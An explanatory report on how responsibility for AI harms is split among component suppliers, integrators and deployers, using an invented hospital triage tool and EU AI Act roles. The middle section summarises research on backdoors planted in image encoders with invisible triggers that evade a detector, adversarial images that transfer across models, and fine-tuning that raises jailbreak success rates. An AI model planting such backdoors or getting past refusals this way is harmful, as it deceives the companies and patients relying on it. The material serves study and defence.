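# Dividing responsibility between suppliers of AI components and the companies that build on them

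## The companies in the chain and what each can know

Companies that sell AI products often build them on models that other companies made. For example, a firm that wants software to read photographs of patients can adapt an existing image model instead of training one from scratch. If the product harms someone, the fault may lie in the original model, in the adaptation, or in a poor fit between the two, and each company may have reason to blame the others. Dividing responsibility means deciding, preferably before anything goes wrong, who tests what, who tells whom about known weaknesses, and who pays.

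Researchers call the network of contributors the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an organisation as "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient as "downstream". The paper's map draws on more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and contains about 9,700 organisations. It leaves out private deals. Because the search began from 36 large model makers, the map has the most detail around them and less about the small firms and hospitals at the other end of the chain.

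### A hospital triage tool

The following case is invented, but each arrangement in it is ordinary. Firm A publishes an image encoder, a trained model that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use. The encoder is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters ("weights") and run it, and A's licence is free. Firm B has a base model, here a broadly trained language model that customers adapt to their own tasks. B sells access to it through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power.

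Firm C fine-tunes both, training them further on a smaller set of data for its own purpose, and combines them into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency from photographs and written notes. Hospital D uses the tool, which wrongly ranks a patient with dark skin as non-urgent, and the patient suffers an injury.

A and B are component suppliers. C is the integrator, the company that builds components into a product and offers it to others. D is the deployer, which uses the finished product in its own work, and the patient is the affected person. Other writers divide the chain differently, and the same term can refer to different roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for a company in C's position, whereas the EU AI Act uses it for one in D's. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar,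 Chmielinski and Chang), a Partnership on AI report on a 2024 workshop, separates the firms that fine-tune a model from those that build applications on it, and lists the sites that host models for download as separate parties. It places patients both among users and among "AI subjects", who are outside the chain. The triage patient is an AI subject, because they neither chose the tool nor used it.

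One company can also fill several of these positions. If B owned the cloud and sold its own triage tool, it would have the knowledge that is split among three firms in the example. Srikumar and her co-authors expect such integration to simplify accountability, but also to give outsiders less visibility and make control more centralized.

The parts are easier to tell apart than the companies. They are the encoder, the base model, the fine-tuned versions of each, and the finished system, which adds C's instructions, filters, ranking rules and screens. Components can be reused because of how they were originally trained. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a developer hides random words in a text and trains a language model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to build an internal representation of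 the words, which is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. Image models are trained differently but on a similar principle. Fine-tuning modifies the trained model without rebuilding it, so the person doing it doesn't need to know how the original was made, and the original builders don't need to know what it will later be used for. This lack of shared knowledge makes components easy to reuse, but it also causes most of the difficulty in dividing responsibility for them.

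### Three ways to obtain a component

How much C can learn about a component and how reliably it can keep using a tested version depend on how C obtained the component.

If C downloads the weights, it has the model itself. It can study the parameters, run the encoder on its own machines, alter it, and keep a copy that stays the same until C changes it. But it may not have the training data. As Srikumar and her co-authors point out, some open models come with training data and code and others with little beyond the weights, so C may have every parameter of A's encoder and still be unable to say how many photographs of dark skin were used to train it. Another drawback is that A cannot monitor what happens to the copies or correct them remotely.

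Access over the internet reverses most of this. The model stays on its maker's computers, and the customer sends inputs and receives outputs through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls on another. The maker can watch for misuse and respond quickly. Customers typically cannot see the model's internals, and they cannot count on the model staying the same. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that makers regularly update their models and reserve the right to change or withdraw them at will. Some makers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this co-creation, in which the supplier contributes the model and computing power while the downstream firm contributes specialist data and expertise. Two firms built legal assistants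 this way by fine-tuning OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

When a company buys a model through a cloud host, as C buys B's, the host comes between the buyer and the maker. The host can control access to the maker's service, and the maker may depend on a different host for its own development work. C then needs both B and the host to keep the service as it is.

| How the integrator obtains the component | What it can inspect | Whether it can freeze a version | What it can change |
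|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Parameters and behaviour; training data only if the supplier publishes it | Yes, by keeping its own copy | The model itself, within the licence, and everything around it |
| Access from the maker | Outputs, and whatever documents the maker provides | Only as far as the maker allows | Its own instructions and software; the model only where the maker offers fine-tuning |
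| Access through a cloud host | Outputs, and documents from the maker or the host | Only while both maker and host keep the version available | As with direct access, subject to what the host offers |

Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that even when a model's weights are public, the software around it can remain a black box. For example, Hospital D could download A's encoder and still learn very little about how C's tool arrives at a rank.

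### The accountability horizon

C knows what the tool is for, that the photographs come from emergency departments, and that a wrong "non-urgent" result can do lasting damage. It doesn't know how the encoder and the base model were made. A and B know at least part of this, but A may not know that its encoder is being used in a hospital.

Each party in a supply chain has what Cobbe and her co-authors call an accountability horizon, the point beyond which it cannot see. An organisation can generally know whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with. Beyond that, it may know nothing of who is involved or where data flows. A may not even know of B, since a free download need not involve any contact between the two firms. The patient sees only hospital D, which sees C and perhaps B, and whether D ever hears of A depends on what C tells it.

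Even with a complete list of names, each party would still lack the others' knowledge. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how one party made the model and where another is using it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no party has enough knowledge of both, or enough control over both, to do this reliably. They even doubt that risk management is a suitable basis for regulating such chains, although the EU AI Act relies on it heavily.

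That conclusion seems too strong. The case for it rests on an analysis of how AI services work and what their contracts typically say, with no count of how often the missing knowledge actually prevented someone from catching a fault. Some faults can be detected from the outside, even if their causes are harder to find. C could run its tool on photographs of patients with dark skin and find that the ranks come out wrong, without knowing anything about A's training data. But C could not easily learn from this test why the ranks were wrong, or whether to fix its own fine-tuning or the encoder.

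Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using an AI system may be unaware of the risks that others built into it. The others may know about a risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several parts and appear only in use. A duty to disclose helps only with the first. Someone has to look for the weaknesses that A never noticed and those that exist only once C has joined the encoder to the language model.

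A large supplier's bargaining power makes it harder for customers to obtain information the supplier keeps secret. The supplier depends little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the supplier for the core of its product. Cobbe and her co-authors describe the usual result as a take-it-or-leave-it contract. They wrote before the EU AI Act took its final form. The Act now requires makers of general-purpose models to give documents to the firms that build on them, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that these documents contain only high-level information and leave significant gaps.

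### Many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, argued that so many officials contribute to government decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is the "problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument at four levels. First, nobody in a software company makes all the decisions. Second, separate groups write separate modules, and some of those groups are outside the company. Third, programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, where software runs a machine, investigators may struggle to tell whether a fault lies in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

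The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists what went wrong: software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability, and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Any one of these failings might have been harmless without the rest.

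Trained models add a further layer, since many people have already contributed to a pre-trained component before anyone builds on it. Its makers also design it for a general purpose, while its users apply it to a narrow one. Cooper and colleagues argue that the maker has a duty to state the limits of appropriate use and the user has a duty to check that its own use is appropriate, but they find the two duties hard to separate. If A said nothing about medical use, A could bear some of the blame. Cobbe and her co-authors stress that suppliers of online services now keep control of their components after the sale, whereas a software vendor in the 1990s might have had all the components together in one package.

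Researchers disagree about whether anyone can trace a harm back to its source. Cooper and her co-authors call it an addressable technical challenge. Neumann and Singh are less optimistic. They borrow the image of a blended soup, in which a taster can tell that something is off but not which ingredient is responsible, and the cause may be the combination. In the case of the triage tool, the answer seems to depend largely on how C obtained its components. C still has its copy of the encoder, so it can run the patient's photograph through the versions from before and after fine-tuning to see where the signal was lost. If B has updated its language model since the injury and no longer offers the old version, C cannot repeat that part of the calculation.

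### Four questions that people run together

"Who is responsible for the patient's injury?" is several questions, and they can have different answers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four senses of the word "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally responsible. For a supply chain, it helps to separate contractual duties from statutory ones, because companies can rewrite a contract between themselves but not a statute. With causation treated as the factual groundwork, four questions remain: contractual duties, statutory duties, legal liability and moral responsibility.

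Causation does little to narrow down who is responsible. Porter and her co-authors use a test under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Suppose that A's encoder picks up warning signs poorly on dark skin, that C's fine-tuning data contained too few such photographs to correct this, and that D's staff followed the ranking without a second look. All three are causes under this test, which does not rank them by importance.

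Legislation requires firms in certain roles to take precautions, and a firm can have such a duty whether or not anyone gets hurt. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for whoever has it, and compatible with that party's other duties. A duty to test its encoder for emergency triage would not be achievable for A, because A does not know about the triage. *What's my role?* (2024) lists ways in which such assignments go wrong: nobody has the task, two parties have it, or nobody told the party that has it. Testing on dark skin could easily be nobody's task, because A might leave it to medical firms and C might assume that a popular encoder had already passed.

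Contractual promises exist only between parties that have an agreement with each other. C has terms with B or the host, a licence from A, and a sales contract with D. A free licence usually includes no promise about quality, and the patient is not a party to any of the agreements.

*Who compensates the victim?* The law may pick someone who did nothing wrong. An employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake, and Cooper and her co-authors note that a system may designate a party as accountable because that party has the money to pay or can explain what happened. D might therefore pay first for a fault that began with C. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people frequently mistake this question for the whole of responsibility. The victim also needs the system repaired and a repeat prevented, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*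 (2025) puts alongside compensation.

Moral blame usually requires that a party contributed to the harm, could have known that it might, and was free to act otherwise. The accountability horizon bears most directly on the knowledge condition, since every company in the chain can say that it could not see the harm coming. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and that it is enough that a person should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. C therefore need not have foreseen the harm to this particular patient to meet the knowledge condition. Image software was known well before 2026 to perform poorly on some demographic groups, and a firm that judges urgency from photographs of people should expect this. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If A could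 escape blame by saying that C would otherwise have picked another encoder with the same weakness, the makers of every other such encoder could say so too, and nobody would be responsible.

He was writing about individuals inside organisations, and his remedy doesn't carry over directly to a supply chain. He would appoint independent, well-informed overseers in advance to watch the structure and recommend changes. He admits that this means "creating more hands", only with better-defined responsibilities. Somebody in a hospital or a ministry has the authority to appoint such overseers, but A, B, C and D have no common superior, so legislation or the contracts between them must assign the role.

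## How faults in a shared component reach finished products

Anyone drafting a statute or contract that requires someone to look for faults needs to know where faults arise and who can find them. C's triage tool can inherit a fault from A's encoder or B's base model, C can introduce one through fine-tuning, or one can arise solely from the way C joined parts that work acceptably alone. There are good experiments on inheritance and fine-tuning. There is less evidence on combinations, and the best measurements come from a medical imaging study unrelated to supply chains.

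### Faults already in the component

The easiest way to show that finished products inherit faults from a shared component is to plant a fault in the component. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted backdoors in two widely used image encoders, CLIP and EVA, and then tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two systems that use these encoders to describe images and answer questions about them. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to notice. In 98 to 100% of cases where it was present, the systems described a different image that the researchers had chosen in advance. LLaVA, for example, described a photograph of a bus as a painting of the Mona Lisa.

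The researchers ran eight benchmarks covering captioning, question answering and the tendency to report objects that are not in the picture. LLaVA's relative error averaged 77.6% with the trigger, while its scores fell by only 1.4 points on average without it. An attacker can plant such a backdoor without knowing anything about the products that will contain the encoder, and the compromised encoder also produced the fault in a larger version of LLaVA with no further work. Products inherit such faults easily partly because many developers leave a ready-made encoder unchanged, or "frozen", for fear of making it worse.

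If C had downloaded such an encoder, its ordinary accuracy tests would have shown almost no sign of the backdoor. A specialised detector might not have helped either. Liu and Zhang tried DECREE, a tool that searches an encoder for signs of a backdoor. It detected an older kind of backdoor in both encoders but missed the new kind in both. They conclude that the best existing methods cannot detect the attack effectively, but they base this mainly on DECREE, the only tool they considered suitable for their setting. Later detectors might do better than those available in 2025.

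C may have a simpler check if it can get the original encoder from A. In the study's scenario, a stranger modifies a clean encoder and publishes the result, so C could compare the two files directly or run the same images through both. On ordinary pictures, the compromised CLIP encoder's outputs had a similarity of about 0.95 to the clean encoder's, and for EVA the similarity was between 0.85 and 0.88. Identical encoders would score 1. The comparison doesn't work if A itself published the compromised version, because C then has no clean copy. It is also unclear how much of a backdoor would remain after C's fine-tuning, since LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 keep their encoders frozen.

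Uneven performance across groups of people can arise without an attacker. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets, using 26 tests of how strongly a model associates social groups with particular concepts. The choice of training data, which only the supplier controls, predicted the bias. Models tended to be more biased when developers had used sophisticated methods to filter the training data for better performance. Such filtering could therefore make A's encoder both more accurate on average and more biased, and C would see only the better accuracy.

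Whether such bias reaches a product is a separate question. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the bias inside encoders such as CLIP with their results in retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a text or the right text for an image. It reports robust evidence that bias carries over, though by its own account the design does not fully establish causation. Bias is also more likely to carry over in retrieval, because the models do it without further training and little separates the encoder from the result. In C's tool, fine-tuning, a language model and a set of ranking rules come between the two. Both studies also deal with social associations, which are not closely related to whether a model recognises a sick patient.

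### Why a weakness may stop at the encoder

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied images subtly altered to confuse a model. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, they set out two conditions that must hold for a weakness in one encoder to affect a product that contains another. First, an alteration made against one encoder must also change the output of the product's encoder. Second, that change must survive the product's remaining parts, including its language model, and alter the final answer.

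The condition about the remaining parts also applies to ordinary weaknesses. Suppose A's encoder barely registers a certain rash on dark skin. This harms a patient only if the rank depends on the rash and the written notes do not make up for the missing information. A fault in a component is therefore a reason to test the products that contain it, but does not prove that they are faulty.

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much images altered to disrupt one version of CLIP affected the captions that several products wrote for them. The scores below measure how closely those captions match ones that people wrote, and higher is better. The "hardened" CLIP had extra training to withstand altered images.

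| Product and its encoder | Clean images | Images altered against standard CLIP | Images altered against hardened CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, standard CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, hardened CLIP | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, encoder from BLIP-2 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, its own encoder | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL, a larger relative of CLIP | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

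Images altered against standard CLIP destroyed the performance of the product that contained it, but lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only about 5%, even though Mei and colleagues allowed alterations twice as strong for the products in the last three rows. MiniGPT-4 was the exception, with a loss of 43%. The last column shows that images that could disrupt the hardened encoder did much more damage to products with other encoders. MiniGPT-4 lost 91% of its score and mPLUG-Owl2 lost a third. According to Mei and colleagues, an alteration has to distort the meaning of the picture more deeply to get past a hardened encoder, and a deep distortion affects other encoders too.

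Later work gives less reason to rely on the limits on transfer. With an improved method, Zhang and colleagues changed LLaVA's answers in 55.4% of cases and the answers of two products with quite different designs in 39.0% and 41.2%. A stronger version that used three encoders at once succeeded in 67 to 82% of cases against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, commercial models whose internals the researchers could not inspect.

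A list of the products that contain A's encoder would therefore be a good first guide to who is exposed, but a company that uses a different encoder could still be at risk. Two encoders can also develop the same weakness independently, for instance because both makers trained on collections with few photographs of dark skin. C could then replace A's encoder with another firm's and still have the fault.

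### Faults introduced by fine-tuning

The makers of language models train them to refuse harmful requests, but later training for another purpose can partly undo this. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten base models with a specialised version of each, fine-tuned for purposes such as medical consultation, finance, programming or Korean. They gave every model 1,000 prompts worded to get around its refusals, and a separate model judged the answers. The average success rate was 44.5% for the base models and 53.8% for the fine-tuned ones.

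The changes varied widely around the average. The rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0% for a small model fine-tuned for reasoning and science in Chinese, but improved from 40.5% to 32.1% for one fine-tuned for Russian. Both medical models got worse, one going from 54.2% to 64.7% and the other from 25.2% to 39.9%. On average, more than four-fifths of the final rate was present before fine-tuning, so a tester who looked only at the finished models would have blamed the integrators for a weakness that was largely inherited.

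Those ten specialised models differ in many ways, so it is useful to look at an experiment in which the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Each run used 9,000 examples. Across three collections of harmful requests, the average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Here too the results depended on the model and the task. The rate for GLM-4-9B hardly changed on average, while the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 46% to 68% on one of the collections after fine-tuning on news sorting.

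A single comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead, however. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, evaluated 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same data and settings complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores, and scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

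A spread of nine points is about as large as the average rises in the two 2026 studies. Those averages cover many models and runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them, and Fraser and colleagues also found a substantial increase in every combination of model and dataset they tried. But an individual result can easily be noise. One of the ten models in *NeST*, a financial one, got worse by 2.8 points, and a different seed might have reversed that. C has one tool and will often have trained it only once, so it would have to repeat both the training and the test to show that its fine-tuning caused a change.

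As a control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Its harmfulness rose much less than it did with answers written by people. This suggests that harmless data makes a model more harmful mainly because the material is new to it, and that the process of fine-tuning itself contributes little. That is a problem for integrators, who usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

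These experiments measured how often prompts got past a model's refusals, not how well a triage tool ranks patients, so they are indirect evidence for C's case. They do show that fine-tuning can damage behaviour nobody meant to change, and that accuracy on the new task may not reveal the damage. When Wang and colleagues repaired their fine-tuned models, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, while accuracy on the four tasks barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%.

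Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence from imaging in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They kept one X-ray encoder frozen and built three classifiers on top of it, from very simple to fairly elaborate. They tested eight diagnostic labels on a set of images balanced by demographic group. The most elaborate classifier was the most accurate on all eight, and raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855. (The AUROC measures how well a model ranks images that show a condition above images that do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But it also widened the differences between racial groups for pneumonia, while narrowing them for lung lesions. All three classifiers used the same encoder, so A could not have known about these differences from its own tests.

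A also could not have predicted the performance gaps by checking how much its encoder reveals about a patient's race. When Gupta and colleagues built classifiers on different layers of the encoder, the early layers held the least information about race but produced the largest gaps. They studied one encoder and one dataset, and they recommend measuring the gaps directly for each task.

A company's ability to repair a model depends on its access to the weights. To restore refusals, Behrouzi and colleagues located the small parts of each base model that respond most distinctively to harmful requests, and retrained only the corresponding parts of the fine-tuned version. The average success rate of harmful requests fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, in tests using prompts from the same collection as the harmful training examples. C could attempt something similar with a model whose weights it has, but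 it would need help from B or the host to repair B's hosted model.

### Faults that exist only in the combination

Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for how the effects of connected components build up, and illustrate it with an invented chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who had a stressful week. The database found relevant messages, the language model followed the plan, and the classifier's mistake is understandable given the messages it received.

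Neumann and Singh argue that the usual audits are poorly suited to such failures. An audit of the language model alone would not include the database. An audit of the finished chatbot might well catch the needless report but often would not explain it. Some components, like the intervention plan here, also run only under certain conditions, so a test without those conditions will not exercise them. The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it makes combined faults plausible but does not show how common they are.

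*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides some numbers, although it addresses a different question. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a yes or a no. A racial gap in errors can come from the scores, if the model ranks one group's images less accurately, or from the cut-off. If the model ranks both groups equally well but scores one higher overall, a single cut-off will produce more false alarms in that group and more missed cases in the other.

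The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models on nine public encoders and tested them separately within each of two hospitals. No model in either hospital had a statistically significant difference between racial groups in how well it ranked images. With a shared cut-off, 107 models had a significant racial difference in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the condition. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of 6. The pattern was the same for another 299 models, most of them on encoders that the researchers had trained, some with racially balanced data. It held even for an untrained encoder with random weights.

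That last result makes it unlikely that the encoders' training caused the gap. A hospital that saw these false alarms might have demanded a better encoder from the supplier, but a new one would probably have changed little. The authors suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test a way of removing the gap.

The integrator sets the cut-off, so in a sense the mistake is the integrator's, and in practice the integrator would have to fix it. But the cut-off is wrong only in relation to the scores, and someone who examined either one alone would see no defect. The result may also not carry over to C's tool, because it comes from X-rays. An encoder for ordinary photographs may be worse at ranking patients with dark skin, and then no cut-off would fix the problem.

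The triage tool's parts can also fail in combination when each works properly on its own. Suppose a nurse writes only "see photo" because the picture seems clear enough without a description. The language model finds nothing alarming in the note, the encoder's score falls slightly below the cut-off, and C's ranking rules treat the lack of alarming text as confirmation of the low score. Testing the language model on full notes would not reveal this problem, and neither would testing the encoder on photographs alone.

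### Tracing a fault to its origin

After the injury, C can look for the cause by replacing one part of the tool at a time and running the same cases again. It first needs a record of the photograph, the notes, the versions of both models, the scores passed between the parts, and the cut-off in force at the time. Neumann and Singh recommend research on methods that track data through every point where components interact.

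The patient's photograph alone is a poor basis for a conclusion, since any model gets some cases wrong. C needs a set of photographs of patients with different skin tones whose true urgency doctors have established. It can then measure the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model calls patients with a disease healthy. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes one way to measure this for chest X-ray encoders. The method is to train a simple classifier on the encoder's output, fix the cut-offs on one set of patients, and compare each group's rate with the largest group's on another set. C could do the same with A's original encoder and then with its own fine-tuned version. C inherited the gap if it appears with the original encoder, and introduced it if it appears only after fine-tuning and does so in several training runs.

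The test images must be new to the encoder, or it may do better on them than on real patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found that one of their encoders had trained on 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images (91%). They could find this out because a list of the encoder's training images was public. They then repeated part of their analysis without that encoder. If A publishes no such list, C's safest course is to use photographs that have never been online.

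C should check the ranking and the cut-off separately for each group. If the encoder ranks patients with dark skin as accurately as other patients and the misses appear only when the cut-off is applied, a different encoder is unlikely to help. C can check this by replacing A's encoder with an unrelated one. C should also test the language model this way, on notes without photographs, before and after fine-tuning, if B still offers the version that ranked the patient.

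Sometimes replacing components does not identify a single cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool misses 20 out of 100 urgent patients with dark skin. C puts A's original encoder back, and the misses fall to 5. C then restores the fine-tuned encoder but returns to an earlier cut-off, and the misses again fall to 5. Either change removes most of the problem, so both are possible repairs. It is then more useful to ask who could have prevented the fault at the lowest cost than where it "really" was, though its location may still matter to a court deciding who pays.

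Hospital D has evidence that none of the suppliers has. It learns which patients the tool ranked as non-urgent turned out to be seriously ill, and if it records skin tone, it can notice a pattern that C's tests missed. D can report that something is wrong, but it cannot tell which of the following explanations is correct.

| Origin of the fault | Who can detect it | Who can repair it | Evidence in the triage case |
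|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited: a planted backdoor | C, if it can compare its copy with A's original; ordinary accuracy tests miss it | C, by replacing its copy; A or the download site, by withdrawing the bad one | C's copy differs from A's original, and the tool fails only on images that contain the trigger |
| Inherited: uneven performance | A, by testing on varied groups; C, by testing the unmodified encoder on its own task | A, by retraining; C, by choosing another encoder or through its own fine-tuning | A's original encoder already ranks urgent patients with dark skin worse than others, and a different encoder does better |
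| Introduced by fine-tuning | C, by testing before and after, over several training runs | C, if it has the weights; otherwise C together with B or the host | The original models show no gap, and the gap appears repeatedly after fine-tuning |
| Combined | C, by testing the whole tool under realistic conditions; D, from what later happens to patients | Usually C, by changing the cut-off, the ranking rules or the way information passes between parts | Each part does equally well across skin tones when C tests it alone, and the misses fall when C changes how the parts connect |

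## Working out which legal role each company holds

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role, which depends on what it supplied, under whose name and for what purpose. Even if C can show that the triage tool inherited its weakness from A's encoder, that doesn't establish who had a duty to prevent the harm. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since amended it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect.

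A company can work out the roles in a product as follows:

1. List each model in the product, and the finished system, as separate items.
2. For each item, find the company that first supplied it in the EU under its own name. This is normally the provider.
3. Check whether the finished system is high-risk, or whether someone has made it so by giving it a new purpose.
4. If it is high-risk, check whether another company has put its own name on it, substantially modified it or built it into a regulated product.
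5. If anyone has trained a general-purpose model further, compare the computing power they used with that of the original training.
6. Look up the date from which each duty applies.

### Models, systems and their providers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service, explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The triage tool is therefore one system containing at least two models, and the system and each model can have different providers.

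A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free, so A's download may count. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers both in and outside the EU.

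A company can also become the provider of a system without selling anything. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Hospital D would therefore be the provider of a triage tool it built for its own emergency department, but it is a deployer if it only uses C's tool in its work.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of who counts as a model's provider. If a firm commissions a model from a contractor and markets it, the firm, not the contractor, is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's download site remains the provider. By the same reasoning, B's cloud host does not become the provider of B's model merely by offering access to it.

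When company C builds a product on company B's model, B is normally the provider of the model and C can be the provider of the system. But if B supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out any use in the EU, and C sold the product in the EU anyway, the Commission would regard C as the provider of the model too.

### Whether an encoder is a general-purpose model

The Act's duties for model providers apply only to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into many systems. Because this definition is hard to check, the Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion, which a model meets if it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text.

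A's encoder generates none of these, so it fails the second part however much computing power A used. A is therefore probably not the provider of a general-purpose model.

That conclusion is not certain, because the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it, because it does one narrow task. A model that fails the criterion still qualifies if it is exceptionally general, and a large encoder could arguably qualify this way. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles) says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data without human labels, should count as general. Developers also use encoders such as CLIP for many different purposes. But most of those uses require someone to add and train further software.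 The Commission also lists no encoders among its examples, and it chose its criterion because it thinks that no other ability makes a model as versatile as generating language.

The answer also affects whether A needs a written agreement with C under Article 25(4), because the exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to whether it meets the first part of the criterion. The Commission estimated the computation used to train eight models with roughly a billion parameters each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at 7.5×10²² operations, while one with only 600 million exceeded it, at 1.3×10²³, because its developer had trained it on far more text.

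### When another firm takes over as provider

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is through its use, if that is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or the triage of emergency patients. The second is through product-safety law, if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. C's tool is high-risk because of its use, and may also be high-risk as a medical device.

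Article 25(1) describes three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider then loses that role for that specific system, though it may have to help the new provider.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider of a high-risk system is to put its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market. A medical supplier that resold C's tool under its own brand would become the provider without changing the software. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* allows the two companies to allocate the obligations differently by contract, but mentions such contracts only for rebranding.

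A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Before selling such a system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment, although Schnurr points out that under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a firm need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect.

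One of his examples is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to rank employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. He finds it harder to say whether the retailer would be making a substantial modification if it only extended the system to all its advertised jobs, retrained it on the past year's applications, or lowered the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings.

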